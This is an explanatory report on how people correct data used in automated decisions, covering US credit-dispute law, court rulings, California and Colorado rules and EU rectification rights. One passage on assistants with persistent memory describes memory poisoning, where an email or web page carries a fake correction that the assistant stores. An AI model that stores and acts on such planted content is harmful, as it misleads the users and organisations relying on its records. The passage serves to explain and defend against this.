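# Correcting the Inputs of Automated Decisions: Rights, Verification and Resistance to Manipulation

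## What correcting an input means, and the two ways it can fail

Lenders, landlords, insurers, employers and public agencies make many of their decisions about people by computer, using data that they or others keep. Some of that data is wrong. A correction is a request to change a stored fact used in such a decision. The person the decision is about, called the affected person, often has a legal right to make one. The best-known rights come from the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers credit reports and similar files, and the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Whoever receives a request usually does not know whether it is correct. Some requests are true, some are honest mistakes, and some come from people who want a better decision than the facts would get them.

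### The path of a record

Credit reporting is a good example of how this works. A credit bureau, which US law calls a consumer reporting agency, compiles reports on how people have repaid their debts and sells them. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate the American market. According to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024), their files cover roughly nine in ten US adults and are the main source of information for millions of lending decisions. Tens of thousands of firms, known as furnishers, voluntarily send them data each month. Most furnishers are lenders and debt collectors.

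A borrower pays a credit card bill on time, but the bank credits the payment to somebody else's account, so its system shows the bill as thirty days late. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), a federal regulator's survey of the three major credit bureaus, describes the steps that follow.

Once a month, the bank sends the bureaus a batch file in the standard Metro 2 format. Each entry contains the borrower's identifying details, the account status and up to 24 months of payment history, so this borrower's entry includes the late mark. The bureau's software screens the file for blank fields and contradictions, such as a closed account with a new balance. The late mark passes because the entry is complete and consistent. The bureaus did not contact borrowers or audit lenders' books to find out whether an entry was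 true.

The bureau then assigns each entry to a person, a step called matching. It has no outside register to match against, and people share names, marry, move and use nicknames, so an algorithm picks the best fit, which is sometimes a stranger's file. In this case it picks the right one. When a second lender asks about the borrower, the bureau assembles a report and usually sells a credit score with it. The score is a derived value, meaning a stored summary, score or conclusion computed from other stored facts. In illustrative figures from FICO, the main supplier of scores, a single card payment thirty days late lowered a score of 780 by 90 to 110 points, on a scale of 300 to 850. The second lender compares the new score with its cutoff and turns the borrower down.

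By now the mistake is in the bank's ledger, the files of up to three bureaus, a score and another lender's paperwork. The borrower can take the correction to the bureau or to the bank, and either route can fail. If the bureau corrects its file but the bank never permanently changes its own record, the late mark returns with next month's batch. It can also return if the bureau deletes the item but fails to suppress it. *Credit Report Accuracy and Access to Credit* (Avery, Calem and Canner, 2004) points out that a change may reach only the bureau that received the complaint. If the bank has meanwhile sold the debt, the buyer's system may have lost the payment record, or the account may appear twice. Even a corrected file does not by itself make the second lender reconsider its refusal.

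False entries can also enter a record when data is first reported, without anyone requesting a correction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the example of credit repair companies that pose as lenders and report invented loans as repaid on time.

### What a correction is not

The borrower could ask for several other things, and it is easy to run them together.

An explanation of a decision does not establish that anything is wrong with it. The lender might say that a late payment led to the rejection, which only tells the borrower where to look. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves a version of this for three popular explanation techniques. Counterfactuals report a small change to the applicant's data that would flip the decision, LIME estimates which way each factor pushes the decision in cases like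 the applicant's, and Anchors finds a set of facts that is nearly enough on its own to settle the outcome. Even if the output clashes with common sense, for example by suggesting that asking for a bigger loan raises the chance of approval, it shows at most that the model errs somewhere among cases like the applicant's, as most models do.

The GDPR does not require a controller (the body that decides why and how personal data are processed) to say which records most influenced a decision, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) observed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A person looking for the error that affected a decision may therefore have to check every record.

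An appeal asks for a different decision, and it can succeed even when every input is correct. If software flags a student for cheating, the student can produce drafts and handwritten notes that the software did not use. A correction can also succeed without changing the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues write x for the true facts about a person, x̃ for the facts on file and d̂ for the model's decision rule. The record is wrong if x̃ differs from x. The person can challenge the decision on that ground if they can prove x and d̂(x) differs from d̂(x̃). A decision-maker who trusts the model then has no good reason to keep the old decision. A borrower with three genuine defaults and one false one can prove that one is false and still be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have "what-if" access, a limited right to run the model on the corrected values, so that they can find out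 beforehand whether a correction would change the decision.

European law separates the right to correct data from the right to contest a decision, as *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) sets out for disabled people assessed by AI systems. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected or incomplete data completed. Article 22 lets them contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene, but only when the decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects.

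Erasure removes an entry without replacing it with the true value, and it can apply to accurate entries too. US credit reports, for example, generally drop late payments after seven years, even if they were recorded correctly. For the borrower with the misdirected payment, erasing the late mark would leave a gap in the payment history, while correcting it would show the month as paid on time.

A person can also change the facts, for example by paying off a debt or earning more. Computer scientists call help with this "recourse". It assumes the decision is correct and looks for a way to earn a better one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that neither real improvement nor strategic error-hunting counts as gaming, even when people do it purely to get a better result. They reserve the word for behaviour that makes someone look more eligible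 than they are, which includes strategic misreporting, or supplying untrue data to get a better decision. The distinction is sound but hard for the recipient to apply, because an honest correction, a real change and a lie can all arrive as the same request to replace an old value with a new one.

### False acceptance and false refusal

Whoever handles the message can err by acting on an untrue correction (a false acceptance) or by turning down a true one (a false refusal). A false acceptance may leave a lender with a loan that goes bad, while a false refusal leaves a person stuck with somebody else's mistake. People who ask for untrue corrections can be honestly mistaken. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau mentions people who believe they paid a bill when they did not, who fail to recognise an account of their own, or who think that paying a debt in collection removes it from their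 credit report.

How much damage each error does depends heavily on the mix of requests. In this invented example, a lender has refused 1,000 applicants. An input was wrong for 100 of them, and 80 of those ask for a correction. Of the 900 whose inputs were right, 90 file false requests. The lender can accept every request, or run a check that passes 90% of true requests and 10% of false ones. In the last row, cheap tools for writing requests have raised the number of false ones to 360.

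| | True requests accepted | False requests accepted | Share of accepted changes that are true | Wrong inputs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything, 90 false requests | 80 | 90 | 47% | 110 |
| Use the check, 90 false requests | 72 | 9 | 89% | 37 |
| Use the check, 360 false requests | 72 | 36 | 67% | 64 |

Accepting every request leaves 110 wrong inputs in the database, up from 100. The check multiplies the odds that an accepted change is true by nine (90% divided by 10%). With 90 false requests, those odds rise from 80:90 to 8:1, so 89% of accepted changes are true. With 360 false requests, they rise from 80:360 to only 2:1, although the check is as accurate as before. To get back to 89% without rejecting more true requests, the check would have to accept only 2.5% of the false ones. In practice, a lender would probably demand more proof, and some people with true corrections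 would not have it.

The check wrongly refuses 8 people. Another 20 had a wrong input but never asked for a correction, so no measure of how well the lender handles requests will count them.

### Why true corrections can still bias a database

Even if every correction were checked perfectly, people would still report the errors that hurt them and leave the ones that help, which is called selective correction. Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, noted that consumers have no incentive to challenge favourable information, even when it is wrong. They also found such errors in their sample, where almost 6% of the large creditors reported borrowers who had fallen slightly behind as paying satisfactorily until the arrears became serious.

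Another example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 100 people have wrong scores, 50 of them 40 points too high and 50 of them 40 points too low. The average error is zero. Now all 50 people with low scores submit true corrections, and the bureau accepts them. Half the errors are gone, but the average score across the same 100 people is now 20 points too high, so the database is both more accurate and more biased. If a lender notices that people at a given score repay less often than before, it may raise its cutoff and refuse some people whose records were right all along.

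Selective correction depends on people knowing which errors hurt them, and often they don't. Avery and colleagues took the credit records of about 300,000 people as of June 2003, built an approximation of one bureau's scoring model, repaired one kind of data problem at a time and recomputed the scores. In every simulation some scores rose and others fell. Closing out-of-date accounts last reported as paid on schedule, for example, lowered about two thirds of the affected scores among people with fewer than four credit accounts and raised fewer than a third. Clearer explanations of how scores work would probably make it easier for people to correct only the errors that hurt them.

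American property tax assessors estimate what each home is worth, and that estimate is the input to the tax bill. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 26 million home sales to study these estimates, which on average are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. They note that correcting the estimate for an overvalued cheap home generally makes the tax fairer, while correcting it for an undervalued one makes the tax less fair. Owners have a reason to complain only when the estimate is too high. If owners of expensive homes complain more, the tax burden shifts towards cheaper homes, even if every complaint is justified.

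That need not outweigh everything else. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied Cook County, Illinois, where a new machine-learning model roughly halved the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes in Chicago in 2021. The estimates were nearly identical when Liu used the values that stood after owners' appeals, so appeals did not undo the gain. However, Liu compared assessments before and after the reform, which would not detect appeals that skewed both by the same amount.

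### An assistant that remembers

The model behind an AI assistant does not ordinarily learn from one conversation to the next. It answers from its training and the text in front of it. To make an assistant remember its user, developers add persistent memory, which is software that stores facts from a conversation, such as "allergic to penicillin", and reuses them in later ones. Retrieval fetches stored text, often by searching for entries that resemble the current question, and places it before the model when it answers. When a user says "that is wrong about me", the assistant may have only the user's word to go on, and if it works for a lender or a benefits office, the user may gain from a false correction. The correction may not even come from the user, since an email or web page that the assistant reads can carry a fake one. This is a form of memory poisoning, which means getting a system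 to store false or hostile content that shapes its later behaviour. A true correction can also fail to take effect. Software that adds a new note beside the old one may fetch the old one next time, and a summary based on the wrong fact stays wrong until something rewrites it. Handling corrections well depends heavily on provenance, the record of where a stored fact came from and who has changed it. If the memory holds only the words "allergic to penicillin", the assistant cannot tell whether they came from the patient or from a line in a forwarded email.

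## United States law: how a disputed record is investigated

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender, landlord, insurer or employer that turns somebody down partly because of a credit report must tell them so. The company must also name the credit bureau that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used, and explain that the person can dispute errors and has 60 days to request a free copy of the report. An employer must give the person a copy before turning them down. None of these rules requires the company to identify the entry that led to the decision, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the main reasons.

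The borrower whose card payment the bank misdirected can see the late mark on the free report and dispute it with the bureau at no charge. One provision of the U.S. Code, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, governs most of what happens next. Congress enacted it in 1970 and has amended it several times since.

### From dispute to answer

The bureau has 30 days to carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", or up to 45 if the borrower sends more relevant information in the meantime. Within five business days it must notify the furnisher, here the bank, and pass on all the relevant information the borrower supplied. The bureau itself must also consider that information.

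Bureaus and furnishers exchange these messages through a web-based system called e-OSCAR. According to the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006), a bureau employee reduced each complaint to one or two of 26 codes, such as "Not his/hers" or "Claims account closed", and could add a few words of free text. The bureaus' trade association said that about 30% of disputes included free text. Some creditors complained that 30% to 40% of disputes reached them under catch-all codes such as "other". TransUnion said it did not typically forward people's documents, though it sometimes corrected a file itself if it could confirm that a document was authentic. The industry has since added a way to send scanned documents through e-OSCAR, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau noted in a 2013 bulletin.

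The trade association gave the regulators the full list of codes but would not let them publish it. The association feared that credit repair companies, which charge people to dispute entries on their reports, would use the list to get accurate entries removed.

Once the dispute arrives, the bank must itself investigate, review what the bureau sent and answer before the bureau's deadline. If the entry turns out to be wrong, the bank must tell every nationwide bureau it reported to. It must also change, delete or permanently block the entry in its own reporting so that the late mark does not return with the next batch. Congress added this last duty in 2003.

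Several furnishers told the two agencies that they investigated by comparing the dispute with their own records. That works well for a mistyped balance or a stranger's account, but badly for this borrower, because the bank's ledger itself is wrong. An employee opens the payment history, finds no payment and selects "Verified as Reported". A statement from the borrower's checking account would expose the mistake if the bureau forwards it and somebody at the bank reads it.

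The borrower could also complain directly to the bank, and federal rules require furnishers to investigate many such complaints. But a borrower can sue a furnisher over a poor investigation only if the dispute went through a bureau. A borrower who writes only to the bank, reasonably assuming that it should fix its own mistake, unknowingly gives up that remedy.

After finishing its investigation, the bureau has five business days to send the borrower the result and a new copy of the report. If the late mark stays on the report, the borrower can add a statement, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps the borrower write it. Later reports that contain the late mark must include the statement or a fair summary of it. TransUnion told the regulators that about 4% of the reports it sent to consumers led to a statement. The statement is a weak substitute for a correction because it does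 not affect a FICO score and lenders do not have to consider it.

If the bureau deletes the late mark, the borrower can ask it to notify companies that received the old report in the previous six months, or in the previous two years if the report was used for hiring. The bureau has to notify only the companies the borrower names. The provision covers deletions and notes of dispute, but does not expressly mention entries that the bureau corrected instead of deleting.

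### When nobody can verify the entry

A bureau must delete or modify an item that the investigation finds inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify. If the furnisher does not respond, the item counts as unverified. TransUnion told the regulators that it automatically deleted an item if the furnisher had not answered by day 28. In April 2004, 6% of the disputes sent to furnishers through e-OSCAR were still unanswered after 30 days.

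This rule greatly helps people with valid disputes. Only the bank holds the ledger, so without this rule it could win by doing nothing. It seems fair to require a firm that chooses to report a debt to have evidence for it. A company that buys old debts may have received little more than a list of names and balances, and the rule stops it from relying on that list alone.

A missed deadline is no evidence of whether the disputed entry is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people file 1,000 disputes, of which 600 are true and 400 false, and that furnishers fail to answer a random 6% of them. The bureaus then remove 36 errors and 24 accurate entries. Errors make up 60% of the removed entries, the same share as among all the disputed entries. The bureaus' trade association made a similar point about real disputes when it said it could not tell whether the data deleted for lack of an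 answer had been accurate.

Deleting an entry when a dispute goes unanswered also rewards persistence. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of going unanswered, a person who filed the same false dispute every month for a year would have a 52% chance of getting the entry deleted at least once. The real odds must be lower, since a well-run bank answers every time, but a person can guess which furnishers are likely to leave disputes unanswered.

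Bureaus have their own incentive to delete disputed items. If a bureau deletes an item within three business days, it need not forward the dispute to the furnisher or send the usual notice of results. It only has to telephone the person and then send written confirmation with a new report. Deleting an entry that matters little to the bureau's customers will often be cheaper than investigating it.

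The bureau may reinsert a deleted item if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then tell the person in writing within five business days. This lets a lender that missed a deadline restore a genuine default. Bureaus must also keep procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing without a certificate. In a 2004 government survey, 13% of people who had got an item removed said that it later came back. However, the certificate is only the furnisher's word, so a bank whose ledger is wrong could certify a mistaken late-payment mark in good faith.

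### Rules against abuse

A bureau can end an investigation if it reasonably decides that a dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for example because the person has given too little information to investigate. Within five business days, it must tell the person why and what information it needs. TransUnion classified about 5% of disputes in 2006 as repeats with no new information, which it could reject without contacting the furnisher.

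Bureaus can easily overuse the frivolous-dispute rule, because a true dispute can look poorly supported. Until 1996, the provision included a warning that contradictory information in a person's file did not by itself make a dispute frivolous. Congress removed that warning when it rewrote the provision, although the bureau's judgement must still be reasonable. Bureaus have also used software to reject batches of near-identical letters, as the law firm Goodwin notes in a review of 2025. Chatbots make that filter less useful, because a credit repair company can use them to vary the wording of a thousand false disputes, and people with true disputes who use them may send letters that sound alike.

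In *Ingram v. Experian* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held that a furnisher must investigate every dispute a bureau forwards, even one it considers frivolous. Only the bureau can therefore reject frivolous disputes submitted through it, although it usually knows less about the account than the furnisher does.

The Credit Repair Organizations Act of 1996 forbids credit repair companies from making misleading statements to bureaus, advising customers to make them, or taking payment before finishing the work. Furnishers may ignore a dispute sent directly to them if they reasonably believe that a credit repair company wrote it or supplied the form. Bureaus have no such express exemption, but they are required to investigate a dispute only if it comes from the person concerned, directly or through a reseller of reports.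 In *Warner v. Experian* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a letter from a credit repair company did not meet this requirement because the customer had played no part in preparing it. A customer who does help prepare a letter may still be asking the bureau to delete a debt they owe.

The fastest remedy is the identity-theft block. If a thief has taken out a loan in somebody's name, the victim can send the bureau proof of identity, an identity-theft report, a list of the fraudulent entries and a statement that they had nothing to do with the transactions. The bureau must then block the entries within four business days, without waiting to hear from the lender. An identity-theft report is a report to a law enforcement agency, and anyone who files a false one can face criminal penalties. People can create the report on a Federal Trade Commission website.

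With a block, the bureau accepts the person's claim first and checks it afterwards, which reverses the usual order. It can refuse or lift the block on three grounds: somebody made an error, the person misrepresented a material fact, or the person received goods, services or money from the transaction. If it lifts the block, it must notify the person as it would for any reinserted item. Speed matters a great deal to a real victim, who may be about to lose a mortgage, but it also makes the block attractive to somebody who wants a true debt off the report before applying for a loan. The threat of prosecution deters such people only to the extent that prosecution is likely.

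### What courts expect of an investigation

Congress inserted the word "reasonable" in 2003, but judges had already been requiring investigations to be reasonable. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), the Third Circuit held that a bureau must sometimes do more than ask the furnisher. Whether it must depends on whether it has reason to doubt the furnisher and how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could do.

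The Fourth Circuit took a similar view of furnishers in *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004). The bank had reported Linda Johnson as jointly liable for a credit card debt, but she said she only had permission to use the card. Bank staff confirmed that her name and address matched their computer records but did not look for the original application. A jury found the investigation unreasonable, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. As in the case of the borrower with the misdirected payment, checking the disputed record against itself was not enough.

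A weak investigation does not always lead to liability. In *Suluki v. Credit One Bank* (2025), the Second Circuit ruled against a person who had disputed a credit card account as fraudulent, because even a reasonable investigation would not have led the bank to conclude that its information was wrong. The rule sensibly limits liability to harm caused by the weak investigation, but it leaves people exposed to the errors that are hardest to detect, such as fraud by somebody who knows the victim's address and date of birth.

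Courts have found it harder to handle disputes in which the parties agree on the facts but disagree about the law, such as when a borrower who never paid argues that the contract did not require payment. In *Chuluunbat v. Experian* (2021), the Seventh Circuit held that bureaus did not have to settle such questions, which belong in court. Some judges then treated any dispute they could label "legal" as outside the Act.

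Two recent appeals rulings moved away from asking whether a dispute is labelled "legal". In *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024), timeshare buyers had stopped paying and argued that their contracts had ended the debt. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the idea that furnishers can ignore legal disputes altogether, and asked instead whether the alleged error was "objectively and readily verifiable". The buyers lost because the meaning of their contracts was unsettled, so the alleged error did not meet that test. In *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), a former tenant disputed a landlord's claim for damage to an apartment, which a debt collector had reported. The Fourth Circuit adopted much the same test, set aside the dismissal of the case and sent it back for the lower court to apply the test.

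On this test, a furnisher must take a dispute seriously if the borrower can produce a judgment cancelling the debt, even though the question is legal. It probably need not do so if the borrower has only an untested reading of the contract. This test seems better than the old one because it depends on what a competent employee could establish within 30 days. It still leaves out people whose argument is right but complicated. The bureau may keep reporting their debts as owed until they win in court, which few will attempt over a few hundred dollars.

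The Supreme Court has widened the range of furnishers that people can sue. In *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024), a borrower said he had repaid a federal loan in full while the agency kept reporting it as overdue. The justices held unanimously that federal agencies are liable under the Act like anyone else. They did not decide whether the loan record was wrong. *Roberts*, too, reached the appeals court before any trial, so the judges had to assume the tenant's account was true.

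Statutes and rulings of this kind establish what bureaus and furnishers must do, but they are poor evidence of how ordinary disputes are handled, because the people who sue are those who kept documents, found a lawyer and suffered a loss worth suing over. Even the two federal agencies, after reviewing more than 120 comment letters in 2006, could conclude only that firms answered most disputes on time. Consumer groups told the agencies that furnishers merely confirmed that an account existed. The industry disagreed, and the agencies did not settle the matter.

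Enforcement cases offer some evidence of how credit bureaus handle disputes in practice, though usually only as allegations. Goodwin describes a pending federal suit in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accuses Experian of failing to notify furnishers in more than two million cases and of missing the deadline more than 100,000 times. The regulator also alleges that Experian relied on furnishers' answers when it had reason to doubt them, which applies the *Cushman* principle to a whole business. Equifax settled claims about its dispute handling in January 2025.

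### California: weighing a request on its evidence

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to correct data held by many larger businesses, including data about employees and job applicants. It largely exempts information that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers, so the California Act matters for files such as a retailer's customer profile or an employer's records. Section 7023 of title 11 of the California Code of Regulations sets unusually specific rules for judging a correction request.

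A business must consider the totality of the circumstances, including what kind of information is in dispute, how the business got it, and what documents either side has. It may refuse to correct an entry that is more likely than not accurate. If the business got the information from somebody else and has no documents to support it, the person's word may be enough to show that it is wrong. Provenance therefore matters directly in law. An address that the customer typed in last week deserves more trust than one from a purchased file with no record of its origin.

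California and federal law can produce different results on the same evidence. Suppose a business has reviewed everything and thinks an entry is 60% likely to be right. In California it may keep the entry. Under federal law, a credit bureau in the same position would have to ask whether it had verified the entry, and a 60% guess looks more like a failure to verify. Across 100 such cases, the California business would keep 40 false entries (false refusals), while a bureau that deleted every entry would delete 60 true ones (false acceptances). California's threshold produces fewer mistakes, though a false entry may harm a person far more than losing a true one harms a business.

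The rules on documents partly make up for that. The business must consider any document the person offers, but it may demand documents only when it needs them to rebut its own evidence. It may ask for more if the information is essential to its operations, and for less if the information seriously affects the person. The second factor is counterintuitive, because high stakes also tempt people to lie. It can be defended on the ground that a wrong refusal does the most harm in those cases, but it leaves the business with less protection where it is likely to want more.

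A business may delete an entry instead of correcting it only if the deletion does not hurt the person or the person agrees. The federal rule lets a bureau delete or modify an entry "as appropriate", which gives less protection to someone who needs a good payment history kept on file.

California's rule also addresses corrected information that later becomes wrong again. The business must correct the information in its existing systems and instruct its contractors to do the same, but it can leave backups alone until it next uses them. Whether it took steps to keep the information corrected is a factor in deciding whether it complied. The regulation gives the example of a business that lets a later delivery from a data broker overwrite the corrected value. Federal law requires the furnisher to certify a deleted item before it can return to a credit report, whereas California lets the business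 choose its method. The business could, for instance, lock the corrected field or compare each new delivery with a list of past corrections.

To limit abuse, a business may refuse a repeat of a request it denied within the previous six months, unless the person provides new documents. It may also refuse a request if it has a reasonable, good-faith and documented belief that the request is fraudulent or abusive. The documentation requirement is a good idea because it lets a regulator later check whether a business has been calling inconvenient requests fraudulent.

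### Colorado: a narrower right from January 2027

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems contained a right to correct personal data, but the law never came into operation. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement keeps the right to correct, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The law firm warned in May that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the date on 20 November.

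The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. A person can ask how to obtain their data and correct what is factually wrong or materially inaccurate, but only after an adverse outcome. Employees and job applicants also have this right, although the state's general privacy law excludes them. Insurers and health-care organisations are partially exempt.

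The right to correct does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or "protected evaluations". An applicant whose record shows somebody else's late payments can correct the payments, but cannot demand a new score. The applicant can request human review of the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. Whether a correction changes the decision may therefore depend on whether the business finds human review commercially reasonable.

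Only the state attorney general can enforce these rights, whereas most of the law on investigations under the Fair Credit Reporting Act has come from private lawsuits. Until 2030, a business will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

Much of the practical detail depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. The draft that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed in August required a business to name each source of the data, including any intermediaries, and to disclose any fact that had triggered an automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, the draft also required a business to explain why it needed any supporting documents it asked for. Where possible, the business would have to put the adverse outcome on hold until it had corrected the data.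 This would have given applicants a protection that federal law does not, because a lender's refusal normally stands while a bureau investigates.

The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October and took comments on it until a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to several parts on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The October draft let people see their final scores and rankings but not correct them, and Crenshaw argued that this access would help fraudsters work out how a model behaves. The worry is reasonable for fraud detection, where a single score can show a fraudster what to change. It is less convincing for tenant screening, because a rejected tenant can hardly spot a wrong input without seeing the score or ranking it produced.

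The October draft would also require a business that does not hold the relevant data itself to list, within 15 days, every third party that possesses or controls it and explain how to exercise rights with each. Crenshaw asked for 45 days and a duty to name only the firm that supplied the data directly. Under that version, a job applicant whose employer bought a mistaken criminal record through two intermediaries would learn only the name of the one that sold it to the employer, and would have to trace the mistake back one firm at a time.

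## European law: the right to rectification and what is known of its use

The General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that keeps data about people in the European Union, from credit bureaus to hospitals and taxi apps. It covers far more kinds of record than the Fair Credit Reporting Act but gives much less detail on how to investigate a disputed one. It does not explicitly require a controller to raise the dispute with whoever supplied the data, or to delete an entry that nobody can verify.

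Article 16, the right to rectification, has two sentences. Under the first, the controller must correct inaccurate data "without undue delay". Under the second, people can complete data that is incomplete for the purpose of the processing, for instance by adding a statement of their own. The rest of the law on rectification comes from the surrounding articles and from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts.

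### From finding the error to contesting the decision

Suppose the borrower with the misdirected card payment, the bank, the credit bureau and the second lender are all in Vienna. Each of the three companies is a controller with its own duties. Even if nobody complains, Article 5 requires each to keep its data accurate, to take every reasonable step to fix or erase what is wrong, and to be able to show that it complies.

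The borrower starts with the right of access in Article 15. The bureau must give the borrower a copy of the data, say what it knows about the source of the late mark, and identify who has received it. The borrower can use this right without having been turned down first.

Article 12 sets the terms for this and every later request. The bureau must respond free of charge within a month, or within three if the requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses, it must give reasons and explain how to complain to a regulator or go to court. If it reasonably doubts the person's identity, it may ask for more information to confirm it. It may charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it has to prove that.

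Article 18 lets the borrower restrict the use of the late mark while the bureau checks it. The bureau may store the entry but needs the borrower's consent to use it in any other way, with a few exceptions such as legal claims and protecting other people's rights. This is stronger interim protection than American borrowers get. Like the American identity-theft block, it is also easy to exploit, because someone with a genuine default only has to contest the entry's accuracy. The restriction lasts only as long as the bureau needs for its check, so checking quickly is the best defence against such abuse.

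If the late mark turns out to be wrong, Article 19 requires the bureau to tell every recipient about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Unlike in the United States, the borrower does not have to name the recipients. However, Article 19 does not mention the company that supplied the data, so the bank could send the late mark again next month.

The Court of Justice addressed almost exactly this problem in *Proximus* (2022). A subscriber asked the Belgian telecoms company Proximus to leave their details out of its phone directories, and it did. Then a routine update from the subscriber's own phone company caused Proximus's system to publish the details again automatically. The Court held that a regulator can require a company in this position to inform both its supplier and the other directories it had passed the details to. The case concerned withdrawn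 consent rather than an inaccurate value, but the same reasoning ought to apply to a late mark that keeps coming back.

The borrower can generally turn to Article 22 to try to reverse the second lender's refusal if software alone made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), which concerned Germany's main credit bureau, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

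Adding a token human reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case brought by four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

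### Who has to prove the error

In 2014 Hungary granted refugee status to an Iranian national, known in court as VP, whose claim was based on their transgender identity. VP had supplied certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stating that VP was born female but had a male gender identity. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female. In 2022 VP used the same certificates to request a correction, and the authority refused because VP had not proved that they had undergone surgery.

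The Court of Justice ruled on the case, *Deldits*, in March 2025. The court's own summary, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), explains that an authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" that it can reasonably expect the person to provide. It may never demand proof of surgery, because such a demand undermines the rights to physical integrity and private life. The demand was also unnecessary for a reliable register, since a medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, can be enough. Excerpts published by the EU's fundamental rights agency as *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) add that a country can restrict the right to rectification only through legislation, and Hungary's requirement was only an administrative practice.

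The authority's position was weak even without the human-rights argument, because it had already trusted the certificates enough to grant asylum and could hardly dismiss them when VP asked it to correct one field. *Deldits* lets a controller ask for proof but limits what proof it can ask for. This guards against some false refusals without forcing the controller to accept every claim.

The ruling does not settle how sure the controller must be, or what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Germany's Federal Administrative Court faced the second question in 2022, when a person asked to change their date of birth in a population register. The court required the person to show that the new date was right, and the person lost. The American rule on unverifiable entries would have favoured the person. The difference makes some sense, because a credit report can omit a debt, but a population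 register needs a date of birth for everyone. The German approach is still hard on people from places with poor birth records, who may know that the registered date is wrong but have no document to prove the right one.

The rule for search engines is closer to the recent American test of whether an error is "objectively and readily verifiable". In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people asked Google to remove links to articles that they said made false claims about their investment business. The Court of Justice held that Google must remove a link if the person shows that a significant part of the content is manifestly inaccurate. The person need only supply evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, and does not need a court judgment. Google does not have to investigate the facts itself. The case concerned erasure under Article 17, but it is probably the nearest European precedent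 for a company that receives corrections to information it did not write.

### Opinions, scores and predictions

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In *Nowak* (2017) the Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. That did not entitle him to correct his answers after the exam, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. The script's purpose was to record what he knew on the day, and his wrong answers were an accurate record of that. The script would have been inaccurate if somebody had swapped it with another candidate's, lost some of its pages, or recorded comments that did not reflect what the examiner thought.

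The same test helped VP. The CJEU reasoned that if the asylum register collected gender to identify people, the relevant fact would appear to be the gender VP lived in, not the one assigned at birth. A register with a different purpose might correctly hold a different value. Anyone checking a correction therefore has to know what the field is for, which a label such as "gender" or "income" may not make clear.

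An opinion often has no correct value to replace it with. An employee whose file contains the note "unreliable" can show that the manager wrote it about somebody else or based it on an absence that never happened. The employee cannot use Article 16 to change the note to "reliable" just because they disagree with it, but they may be able to add a statement giving their side.

Predictions raise a similar difficulty. Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018 give the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer puts a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The classification would not be inaccurate if the patient never fell ill, because it was only a statement of probability. Similarly, if a lender's credit scores give 100 people a 20% chance of default and 20 of them default, the prediction was right even though the other 80 repaid.

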